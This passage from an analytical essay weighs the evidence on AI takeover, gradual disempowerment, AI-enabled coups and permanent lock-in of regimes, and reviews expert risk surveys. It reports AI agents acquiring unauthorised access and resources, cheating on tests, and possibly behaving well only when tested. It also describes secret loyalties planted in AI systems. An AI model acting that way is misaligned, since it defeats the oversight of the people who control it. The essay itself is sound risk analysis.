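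Incidents like these can also make a takeover less likely by alarming people in time to prevent it. Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false partly because he expected plenty of "warning shots" before any trillion-dollar disaster. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed the part of training in which models learn by trial and error, to improve safety. The same incident can therefore strengthen the case that AI systems develop the wrong aims while weakening the case that those aims will end in disaster. Which effect is larger depends on how long the caution lasts.

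### Safe because they aren't yet capable enough

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers from the company's own models. The part on models with the wrong aims makes eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post that explains the reasoning, calls this claim the most important of the eight. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the danger from models with the wrong aims as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

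METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but disagreed with much of the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

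The review was fairly brief, and its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. Some examples in the internal version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Safety that comes from limited capability can disappear quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that an AI system is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 30% chance that a capable system tries to cause one, and a 50% chance that people fail to stop it. The risk is then 0.15%. If better models raise the first probability to 90% and the other two stay the same, the risk is 13.5%. The initial risk was low, but that was almost no evidence that the other two probabilities were low.

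METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

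METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thinks the models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. This weakens any safety case that depends on what a model can't do.

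Tests of a model's aims have a different problem, which is that a model could behave well only while people are testing it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds to Carlsmith's list the condition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in real use, which would make this possible. Anthropic says that one limitation of its report is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

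There is good evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and that today's systems are safe largely because their abilities are limited. The evidence doesn't yet show that more capable systems would seek lasting power, gain it and keep it. People who expect a takeover still rely mainly on argument for those steps.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the strongest cases that an AI takeover is likely. It argues that AI won't stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that the result would be lethal. The history of the board game Go supports the first claim, since AI went in about a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But a Go program can play itself millions of times under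 fixed rules, while an AI can't rehearse taking over the world that way and might get only one real attempt.

### Losing power without a fight

Carlsmith's fourth premise requires AI systems to seek power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no AI system tried to take it. On this view, economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, this need will fade, and people will have to rely on votes and laws alone. A government that gets its money from AI companies may have little reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states can already ignore theirs.

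Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the law, and people who get their news and companionship from AI may stop objecting. No single step looks like a takeover. Anyone who refuses a step falls behind a competitor who takes it, so people might see where this is heading and still be unable to stop it.

The main objection is that if AI systems follow our instructions, we can ask them whether we are losing control and how to keep it, and we would have strong reason to act while we still had power. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that knowing about a problem doesn't make competitors cooperate, as the slow response to climate change shows. But governments can sometimes overcome competitive pressure. They have taxed and regulated very profitable industries, sometimes against fierce opposition.

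The objection also means that the argument needs a further step to reach an AI takeover. If the systems don't do what people ask, the problem is again that they have the wrong aims. If they obey only a few owners, those owners hold the power, and the result is an oligarchy. The clearest case of takeover by this route falls between these two. The systems follow instructions well enough to sell, but they don't do what anyone would want on reflection, and people depend on them too much to switch them off.

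Most of the available evidence for this route is weak in the sense defined above. For example, companies would give more work to AI whether people were going to lose control or simply become richer. A government trying and failing to take back decisions it had given to AI would be stronger evidence.

### The sceptics' case

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are too unreliable to take over, at least for now. Waymo made its driverless taxis reliable within small areas of suburban Phoenix before letting them go further. AI agents, by contrast, were released to the public able to do many things, but not reliably. If a plan has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole plan works about 36% of the time. Someone trying to seize power might not act on those odds, because a failed attempt would alert everyone to the threat.

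The protection is real but may not last, because if each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, the same plan works 90% of the time. Skorburg expects the gap between capability and reliability to close eventually, mostly because people will reorganise their work around AI. He worries more about that reorganisation than about a rebellion, so his scepticism about a sudden takeover is not an argument against Kulveit and colleagues' concern.

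Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower. They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Taking over the world is a very open-ended task. An AI can't practise persuading an army to change sides against an answer key, as it can with mathematics.

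The point about slow adoption is strongest for AI systems that act only with permission. A company may take years to reorganise around AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anybody to adopt them. An AI that seized some computers would, however, still need electricity, chips and people willing to maintain the machines, and hacking would provide only some of these. The sceptics' argument is therefore still evidence against a quick victory, even if not against an attempt.

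Thorstad objects to the step from "power is useful" to "AI will seek it". Power would help with almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that an AI would pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Most people would find more money useful, but few rob banks to get it. Thorstad thinks that writers who give this step a high probability have not adequately justified doing so.

Carlsmith's estimate is very sensitive to this point. If we lower the probability of his fourth premise from 65% to 5% and leave the others unchanged, the total falls from 5% to 0.4%. If we raise it to 90%, the total rises to 7%. The 2026 incidents are some evidence against Thorstad's position, since agents did acquire access and resources that nobody had given them. But they seem to have done so to complete short tasks, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that cheating in tests would develop into an attempt to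 take permanent control.

A better reply would need evidence of what capable systems do when they believe they have a real chance of lasting power. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure this. Companies publish results from behavioural tests of their models, but it is hard to tell whether training has given the models better aims or only taught them to pass the tests.

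## How AI could make a regime or set of values permanent, and when that is bad

A person or AI system that seizes power still has to keep it. Past rulers lost power because they died, their heirs wanted something else, their own soldiers turned on them, or a stronger neighbour invaded. People who worry about lock-in think advanced AI could remove these causes of change, so that a regime or set of values might last as long as civilisation. That would not necessarily be bad, since the values might be good.

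### Keeping a goal fixed

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can, people could perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values. They could also build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is a claim about what is technically feasible, and it leaves open whether anyone will do it.

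AI could preserve a regime's values more exactly than people can. Human societies hand down their values through books, schools and example, and each generation changes them a little. An AI system's goals depend on its weights, which are numbers that a computer can copy exactly. Suppose a regime keeps ten copies in different places, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces the lost ones every January. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. A single cause that affected every copy, such as an order from the regime itself, would therefore be a far greater threat than fire or decay.

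Someone must also apply stored values to cases that nobody foresaw when the values were written down. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, suggests that a dominant power could train an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, then let it run the country or settle disputes among the AI systems that did. As those systems learned and changed, the power would periodically reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the American constitution to the Supreme Court.

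AI enforcers would not drift or rebel as human officials do. AI military and police systems could obey the constitution and watch for anyone building systems that didn't. Rulers would not have to die either. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

A permanent regime might not look oppressive. If most new minds are AI systems, somebody will choose those systems' preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A ruler whose subjects were designed to approve of the government would not need to spy on them. Values could also become permanent without a dictator. Religious believers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their faith, and other communities might press their members to do the same for political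 beliefs.

The remaining threats come from outside. A power that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies. It could use AI to predict droughts and epidemics and to avoid blunders. If civilisation eventually discovered every possible technology, there would be no new inventions to upset the existing order.

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. This definition covers more than regimes that never change. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change a great deal afterwards, but the long-run future could still depend on who won. Lock-in in this sense is more likely than a permanent regime, and often less drastic, so an estimate for one shouldn't be used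 for the other.

### From a coup to a permanent regime

Much of this requires somebody to control the AI systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could get that control, even in a democracy. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, a head of government could insist on systems loyal to one person. Somebody inside an AI company could instead give its systems a secret loyalty, which might go undetected while armies and ministries adopted them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and act before their rivals caught up.

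Making AI obedient would not prevent an AI-enabled coup, and could make one easier. But if the plotters relied on AI to seize power and no longer had many people to oversee it, they would struggle to stop it from taking power for itself, so some attempted human coups might end as AI takeovers.

A successful coup may secure power for only a few years. MacAskill argues that a few years could be enough for lock-in, because a government that is secure for ten years can use them to make itself secure for the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

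How well this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, but the risk stays at 10% per period, a regime has only a 17% chance of surviving the first 17 periods, about 1.3 million years in all, and is certain to fall eventually. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The risk must therefore shrink over each longer period, not just per year.

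If escape velocity is possible, the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for a permanent regime. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have passed it. Their constitution has lasted, in recognisable form, for over 250 years. If the United States gets superintelligence first and builds its constitution's liberal ideals into institutions that AI enforces, the founders will have shaped the long-run future without knowing it.

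### What could still bring it down

Every past regime that meant to last forever has either fallen or changed almost beyond recognition, or is still young, which is a reason to doubt that AI could make one permanent. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. The analogy shows that stability can follow a long period of instability, but it gives no reason to think that history will settle in this way. The argument therefore depends on whether AI would remove the causes of past change.

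Japan's rulers largely eliminated firearms and kept a social order dominated by the samurai for more than 200 years. Clarke and Whittlestone describe how this ended after 1853, when the threat of Western colonisation forced Japan to take up firearms again, along with many Western customs that its elite disliked. The regime had held back technology at home but could not stop other countries from developing it. A world government would have no foreign countries to threaten it, which makes lock-in more plausible, though Japan's example covers only about two centuries, far less than a million years.

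If several powers survive, competition might force each of them to keep changing, because a country that clung to an old constitution could fall behind one that didn't. But MacAskill thinks rivals might settle into a permanent balance if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Two countries could also sign a treaty and have AI systems enforce it on both sides. Defence might be especially easy in space. Sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours, so whoever was strongest at the time might claim most of the stars and never lose them.

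But every earlier advantage for defenders, such as castles and trenches, was temporary, as MacAskill acknowledges. A treaty would also require each side to check the goals of the other's AI systems, which people can't yet do reliably even for their own. The existence of rivals is therefore a good reason to doubt that lock-in would come quickly, unless one country gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest. MacAskill expects that to happen if AI advances speed up further AI advances, because even a small lead could then become decisive.

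A ruler who stayed in power for a million years would also have plenty of time to reconsider, and might hand power back. MacAskill accepts this, but he thinks dictators would reflect less than other people because nobody could force them to hear opposing arguments. A ruler who feared changing their mind could rule that out by altering their own preferences, though this would take unusual confidence. A merely selfish ruler would have little reason to do it, so their hold on power could be permanent even though their values could still change.

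The people who write the constitution could also make mistakes, but these would not necessarily make the regime less stable. A mistake could instead make permanent something nobody had intended. Suppose the constitution protects "citizens", and a century later there are billions of digital minds that may or may not qualify. The original AGI could rule on whether they do, but the founders might have hated its ruling. If the AGI's aims turned out to differ badly from human ones, the result would be an AI takeover. Only a mistake that broke the system of enforcement would make change possible again.

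Even people who take lock-in seriously disagree about how strong the argument is. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his case that this century matters more than any other, and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Martin finds a stable global totalitarian regime not very plausible, because totalitarian states are rare and a moderate rise in authoritarianism is much more likely. He makes an exception for AI that is extremely good at persuasion, which he finds hard to analyse at all.

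MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible futures differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This figure is his judgement, not a calculated result, and it isn't a one-in-three chance of lock-in. If a good and a bad future are equally likely now, the variance would fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance that events this century completely settled which one we get. It would fall by the same amount if events were certain to shift the odds to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other without settling the outcome.

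### Better or worse than what?

Suppose an open future, in which nobody fixes anything permanently, has a 50% chance of ending well. Locking in a regime with a 30% chance of being good would raise the probability of a bad outcome from 50% to 70%, while locking in an equally permanent regime with a 70% chance of being good would lower it to 30%.

If each of these lock-ins has a 10% probability, one adds 2 percentage points to the total risk and the other removes 2, so preventing both would leave the total risk unchanged. But if somebody could replace the worse regime with the better one whenever the worse one would have arisen, the total risk would fall by 4 points. Lock-in can therefore make no net contribution to the risk even when the regimes people might choose differ greatly.

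If the first regime fails, a rival might lock in something worse. Suppose there is an even chance of that and an even chance that the future stays open. If the rival's regime has only a 10% chance of being good and an open future has a 50% chance, the future ends well 30% of the time (half of 50% plus half of 10%). Locking in the first regime, which also has a 30% chance of being good, then doesn't make a good future less likely. The first regime's supporters will naturally say that this is the situation they face, and MacAskill points out how tempting the reasoning is. A liberal may think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a fascist government, and a fascist may feel the same about liberal democracy.

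A sceptic could object that nobody can tell which permanent regime would be better over millions of years, so we should concentrate on preventing extinction. One of MacAskill's two replies is that the same doubt undermines a common reason for preventing AI takeover. The AI systems would probably build a civilisation, so anyone who thinks a takeover is bad for the long-run future must believe that some civilisations are better than others. It would be odd to believe that but have no view at all about which human regimes are better.

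His other reply is that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if nothing on Earth did. If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance that our region stays empty. If the replacements were as good as us on average, the loss from extinction would be about 75% smaller than it appears. These are guesses, but they matter for comparing the scenarios, because a badly chosen permanent regime would occupy space that another civilisation might have used better.

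MacAskill's first reply is the stronger one, but it shows only that people who worry about takeover already make the same kind of prediction, not that we can predict which regimes would be good. Some predictions are also easier than others. Like Davidson, MacAskill expects a person who seized that much power to have a worse character than most, and he thinks such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment. It is much harder to say whether a permanent version of today's democracies would be better or worse than an open future.

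### Where an open future leads

MacAskill's essay on permanence belongs to the series *Better Futures*, which argues for improving the futures in which humanity survives as well as making survival more likely. It treats the expected value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how well things go if we do. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation achieves on average 10% of what it could, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while raising the average achievement to 20% would bring it to 16%.

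The second figure is low in this example because MacAskill thinks a great future is hard to reach. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a world of abundance could contain a moral catastrophe, and that a near-ideal future is a narrow target. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, a later essay in the series argues that humanity could very well miss that target. On this view, the future could turn out badly even if it is left open.

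If good futures are a narrow target, an open future might have a 90% chance of falling far short of what was achievable. Even the worst lock-in could then raise the probability of a bad outcome by only 10 percentage points, while the best could lower it by 90. By this measure, lock-in looks more like an opportunity than a danger, partly because the measure counts a mildly disappointing world and a world of torture as equally bad.

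An open future might tend towards good values, because people can debate, notice mistakes and learn from one another's experiments. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI could help by pointing out biases and gaps in moral arguments. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older generations die off, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, a society that designs its successors to share its values could lose one of its main ways of improving.

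The opposite view is that nobody has controlled the course of history. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that competition has mostly shaped it so far. Farming societies could feed more people than hunter-gatherers could, so they gradually killed the hunter-gatherers off, regardless of which way of life was better. Countries later had to industrialise or fall behind, even when industrialising went against their values. If this competition continues, countries will have to keep spending resources on it that they could have used to build a better world. Martin describes a worse version, in which AI makes propaganda so effective that the most ruthless ideologies spread fastest.

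Both views can be put in the same terms. Let g be the probability that today's values would lead to a good future if we fixed them now. In an open future, let c be the chance that people correct bad values and d the chance that they lose good ones. The open future ends well with probability g × (1 − d) + (1 − g) × c, so staying open is better if

(1 − g) × c > g × d.

The table uses invented figures for an optimist and a pessimist about open societies.

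| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Today's values are good (g) | 40% | 40% |
| People correct bad values (c) | 67% | 17% |
| People lose good values (d) | 25% | 50% |
| An open future ends well | 70% | 30% |
| Effect of locking in today's values on the risk of a bad outcome | +30 points | −10 points |

The optimist and the pessimist have the same opinion of today's values but disagree about whether to make them permanent. The formula also shows why people who are confident in today's values find lock-in attractive. Someone who gives those values a 90% chance of being good should want to keep the future open only if correcting bad values is more than nine times as likely as losing good ones. Few past moral reformers now seem to have deserved that much confidence, which is a good reason to set g well below 90%.

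Nobody has measured c or d. The abolition of slavery was a correction and the fall of the Weimar Republic was a loss, but we can't establish a rate from a list of such cases, particularly when we judge them by the values we ended up with.

One compromise is to make only a few basic rules permanent, such as a ban on weapons that could kill everyone, and leave everything else open. That would reduce the risk that an open society destroys itself. But rules need enforcement, and Martin warns that surveillance introduced for a good reason, such as stopping terrorists from misusing AI, could gradually be used for other purposes. MacAskill worries that a small set of agreed moral norms could lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. A measure that prevents human-caused catastrophe might therefore make lock-in more likely.

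### How long institutions have lasted

The Catholic Church has existed for almost 2,000 years, longer than any government now in power. If a similar institution had an even chance of surviving each period of 2,000 years, its chance of lasting a million years would be the same as that of getting 500 heads in a row when tossing a coin. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need an annual risk of failure of about one in 1.4 million.

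An institution's good record can't establish that its risk of failure is that low. An institution with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each year would still have a 78% chance of surviving for 250 years, the age of the United States, while one with a one-in-a-million chance would almost certainly survive. Seeing an institution last that long therefore favors the one-in-a-million estimate over the other by a factor of only about 1.3. We also hear mostly about the institutions that lasted, which makes survival look more common than it was.

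An institution can also last a long time while its values change. The Church, for example, once condemned lending at interest and now runs its own bank. But institutions and values do seem to help each other last. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should have, summarises economics research finding that institutions shape people's incentives and that people's values affect how well institutions work. This could make a society hard to change by reforming only its institutions or only its values. It could also make lock-in harder, since a ruler who controlled the laws but not what people cared about would control only part of what kept the system in place.

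Attempts to suppress rival beliefs have a mixed record. MacAskill recounts that Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In 16th-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. These cases are good evidence that powerful people often try to make their values last, but not that they succeed. So far, it has been easier to destroy an alternative permanently than to keep an order in place. The Cathars never returned, but the papacy that defeated them later lost much of Europe to the Reformation.

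### When people and chatbots learn from each other

Values might also become fixed without anyone intending it. A language model learns from what people write, people pick up ideas from the model, and the next model learns from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could leave a whole population confident in the same false beliefs.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making independent measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines everybody's opinions and reports back, and the people treat its report as fresh evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. With λ₁ for how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ for how much each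 person trusts the AI, the group fails to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Above this threshold, each pass through the loop adds more shared confidence than is lost. Confidence then grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 people, this happens if each side gives the other's opinion slightly more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own. In simulations, the group reached the truth when the left-hand side was 0.9, but settled on a wrong answer every time when it was 1.1.

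The threshold is easier to reach in the model than in reality. In the model, people never talk to one another and never realise that the AI is repeating their own views. In reality, people tend to trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group, as Qiu and colleagues note. People also check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than human opinion. The model also covers only factual beliefs. Questions of value may have no correct answer, so the result doesn't show whether a society that came to agree on its values would have agreed on bad ones.

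Qiu and colleagues next used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and an AI authority. The simulated people began with opinions from a debating forum on four subjects, including population decline and American campaign finance. In each round they consulted the authority, which had read all their opinions, and then revised their own. Over 200 rounds they moved towards the same view, usually an extreme one at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some agreement was to be expected, because every participant was the same model, with instructions on how much to trust the authority, and none of them received any new evidence.

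The third part of the study used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. More strikingly, on their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three of the site's switches to a new model version that they could study.

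An abrupt change on a known date is better evidence than a gradual trend, because most other influences on users change slowly. But when Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, the result was weaker. All six measures of variety fell after a new version arrived, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount. They say they aren't yet certain why the drops occur. New versions might be better at certain tasks and so attract more questions about them.

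This is early evidence that chatbots can narrow what people write about, but it is far from showing that the effect is permanent. The data cover one year, the users could read and talk elsewhere, and nobody tested whether variety would return if the model changed or people stopped using it. A trial that randomly gave people different versions of a chatbot, as Qiu and colleagues propose, would help establish the cause. To learn about lock-in, researchers would also have to keep measuring variety after the trial ended.

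### Will large democracies turn authoritarian?

The closest thing to a forecast of political lock-in comes from the ninth wave of LEAP, the expert survey behind the earlier catastrophe forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, as classified by the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy. Two currently are, China and Russia. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) will have joined them, and a 5% chance that five or more of the ten will be authoritarian.

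Without any assumption about the pace of AI, the median expert expects the number to stay at about two. Rapid progress may still add less than 25 points to the risk, because an expert who expects no change can also give a sizeable chance to two democracies failing. The institute's summary doesn't give that chance for forecasts that assume no particular pace. The experts who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, and widen the range of political outcomes.

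A 25% chance would be a sharp break with recent experience. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes both full democracies and authoritarian states as extremely stable over the index's 19 years. Democracy Without Borders reports that only seven of 167 countries changed category in 2025, and five of those became more democratic. But the index calls the United States a glaring exception to an otherwise steadier year.

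Another index looks worse. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gains in democracy since 1978 have been wiped out, and Fortune (2026) reports the institute's estimate that 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. This makes the experts' forecast easier to believe. But it is also evidence that political systems don't stay fixed, since the world gained and lost so much democracy within five decades. We can't tell from the indexes whether AI will make the next authoritarian governments harder to remove than past ones.

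If the forecast came true, two more authoritarian governments in 2040 would lead to lock-in only if at least one of them kept power indefinitely and either dominated the world or held a lasting share of it. As an illustration, if there is a 25% chance of two such governments, a 10% chance that one of them then dominates the world, and a 30% chance that a dominant government makes itself permanent, the chance of a permanent world regime by this route is 0.75%.

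Lock-in could also happen without any democracy falling. China or Russia could entrench its present system, or a democracy could make its own values permanent while still counting as a democracy on every index. A survey about lock-in would have to ask how long an authoritarian government existing in 2040 would last, and whether AI had replaced the soldiers and officials who might otherwise have brought it down.

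## How experts divide the risk, and how far their numbers can be trusted

Many people have estimated the total risk from AI, but very few have divided it among takeover, human-caused catastrophe and lock-in. The most direct attempt is a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran in August 2020 and published in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

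Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. Three were kinds of takeover. In one, a single hostile system quickly dominates the world. In another, many systems learn to seek influence and eventually push humans aside. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI made worse. Respondents could also give some probability to "other scenarios".

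### Medians that don't add up

The median answer was 10% to 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". These medians add up to at most 82.5%, even though the six options cover every possible cause of the catastrophe.

The shortfall arises because a median takes no account of how far the highest answers lie above it. Imagine three researchers and three scenarios. Each researcher gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is then 10%, and the three medians add up to only 30%, while the means are 33.3% each and add up to 100%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents had strong and conflicting opinions of this kind. Their mean answers were 15% to 18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for "other", which comes to slightly more than 100%. (The survey told people to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an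 hour, so even the means need not add up exactly.)

Adding medians also gives the wrong share for a group of scenarios. The medians for the three kinds of takeover add up to less than 40%, but when the surveyors first added up each researcher's answers, the median total was 50%. They published no such total for war and misuse together, so we can't tell from the medians how much of the risk these researchers attributed to human-caused catastrophe. Lock-in wasn't a separate option, so a respondent who feared a permanent dictatorship might have put it under misuse, war or "other".

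For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty we have about a fair die).

Some respondents may have been answering different questions. The survey counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI could have prevented, had one been built. The surveyors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and opinions were already changing when it was run. Since they began working in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system.

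### Ord's estimates, then and since

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known estimates covering several dangers at once. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in ten from "unaligned" AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. The closest figure for lock-in is the one in 50 for "other" dangers of human origin, which include dystopias but also nanotechnology and aliens. The AI figure may or may not include people misusing AI that obeys them, because Ord never defines "unaligned", as the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out.

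Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. These ranges overlap, so Ord's ranking of AI above engineered pandemics could be wrong.

The forum post calls a factor of three surprisingly confident, and other people's estimates support this. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100, over 300 times lower than Ord's one in 30 for existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, but that would explain the whole gap only if an engineered pandemic were hundreds of times likelier to ruin humanity's future than to end the species. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad argues that Ord doesn't give enough support for his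 estimate and that many of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude lower, though Thorstad doesn't think those have much credible support either.

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of the main risk estimates had changed much. The risk from nuclear war had risen and the risk from climate change had fallen, while for pandemics and AI, some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. In a November 2025 interview for the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he described four dangers from AI: takeover by a misaligned system, a power grab by people using AI, extinction through a technology such as a bioweapon, and a gradual loss of control. He said he did not know which posed the most risk, and that some attempts to solve one make others worse.

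Ord is also very uncertain about when advanced AI will arrive. His 80% interval for AGI runs from about three years to more than 100 (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). He complains that people take the single best guess from a forecast and ignore the error bars. Many people have treated the one-in-ten estimate the same way.

### The view from a summit

A more recent survey took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety. Its organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the lowest and highest were 5% and 95%.

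This total doesn't divide the risk among scenarios, and respondents' comments suggest they would divide it very differently from one another. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another thought full extinction would be hard to bring about, and most of their estimate came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

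The survey also asked where the field should put more or less effort. Forty-three of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly toward less work on takeover by misaligned AI.

According to a critic of the survey, such a result could arise because the organisers invite people partly for sharing certain ideas, give them memos by some of the most prominent people in that group, poll them, and then present the answers as the views of the field's leaders. Several widely read memos had argued for more attention to human power grabs. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. That is a reasonable defence of the memos, but it doesn't address the invitations.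 Hardly anyone who thinks AI is harmless goes to a summit on existential security, so the 25% reflects the views of people who had already decided that the danger deserves their careers.

### Why wanting more work is not an estimate of risk

The summit's guests may think human power grabs are more dangerous than misaligned AI, but the 73% doesn't measure that. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, and someone with that view could still consider it a very large danger.

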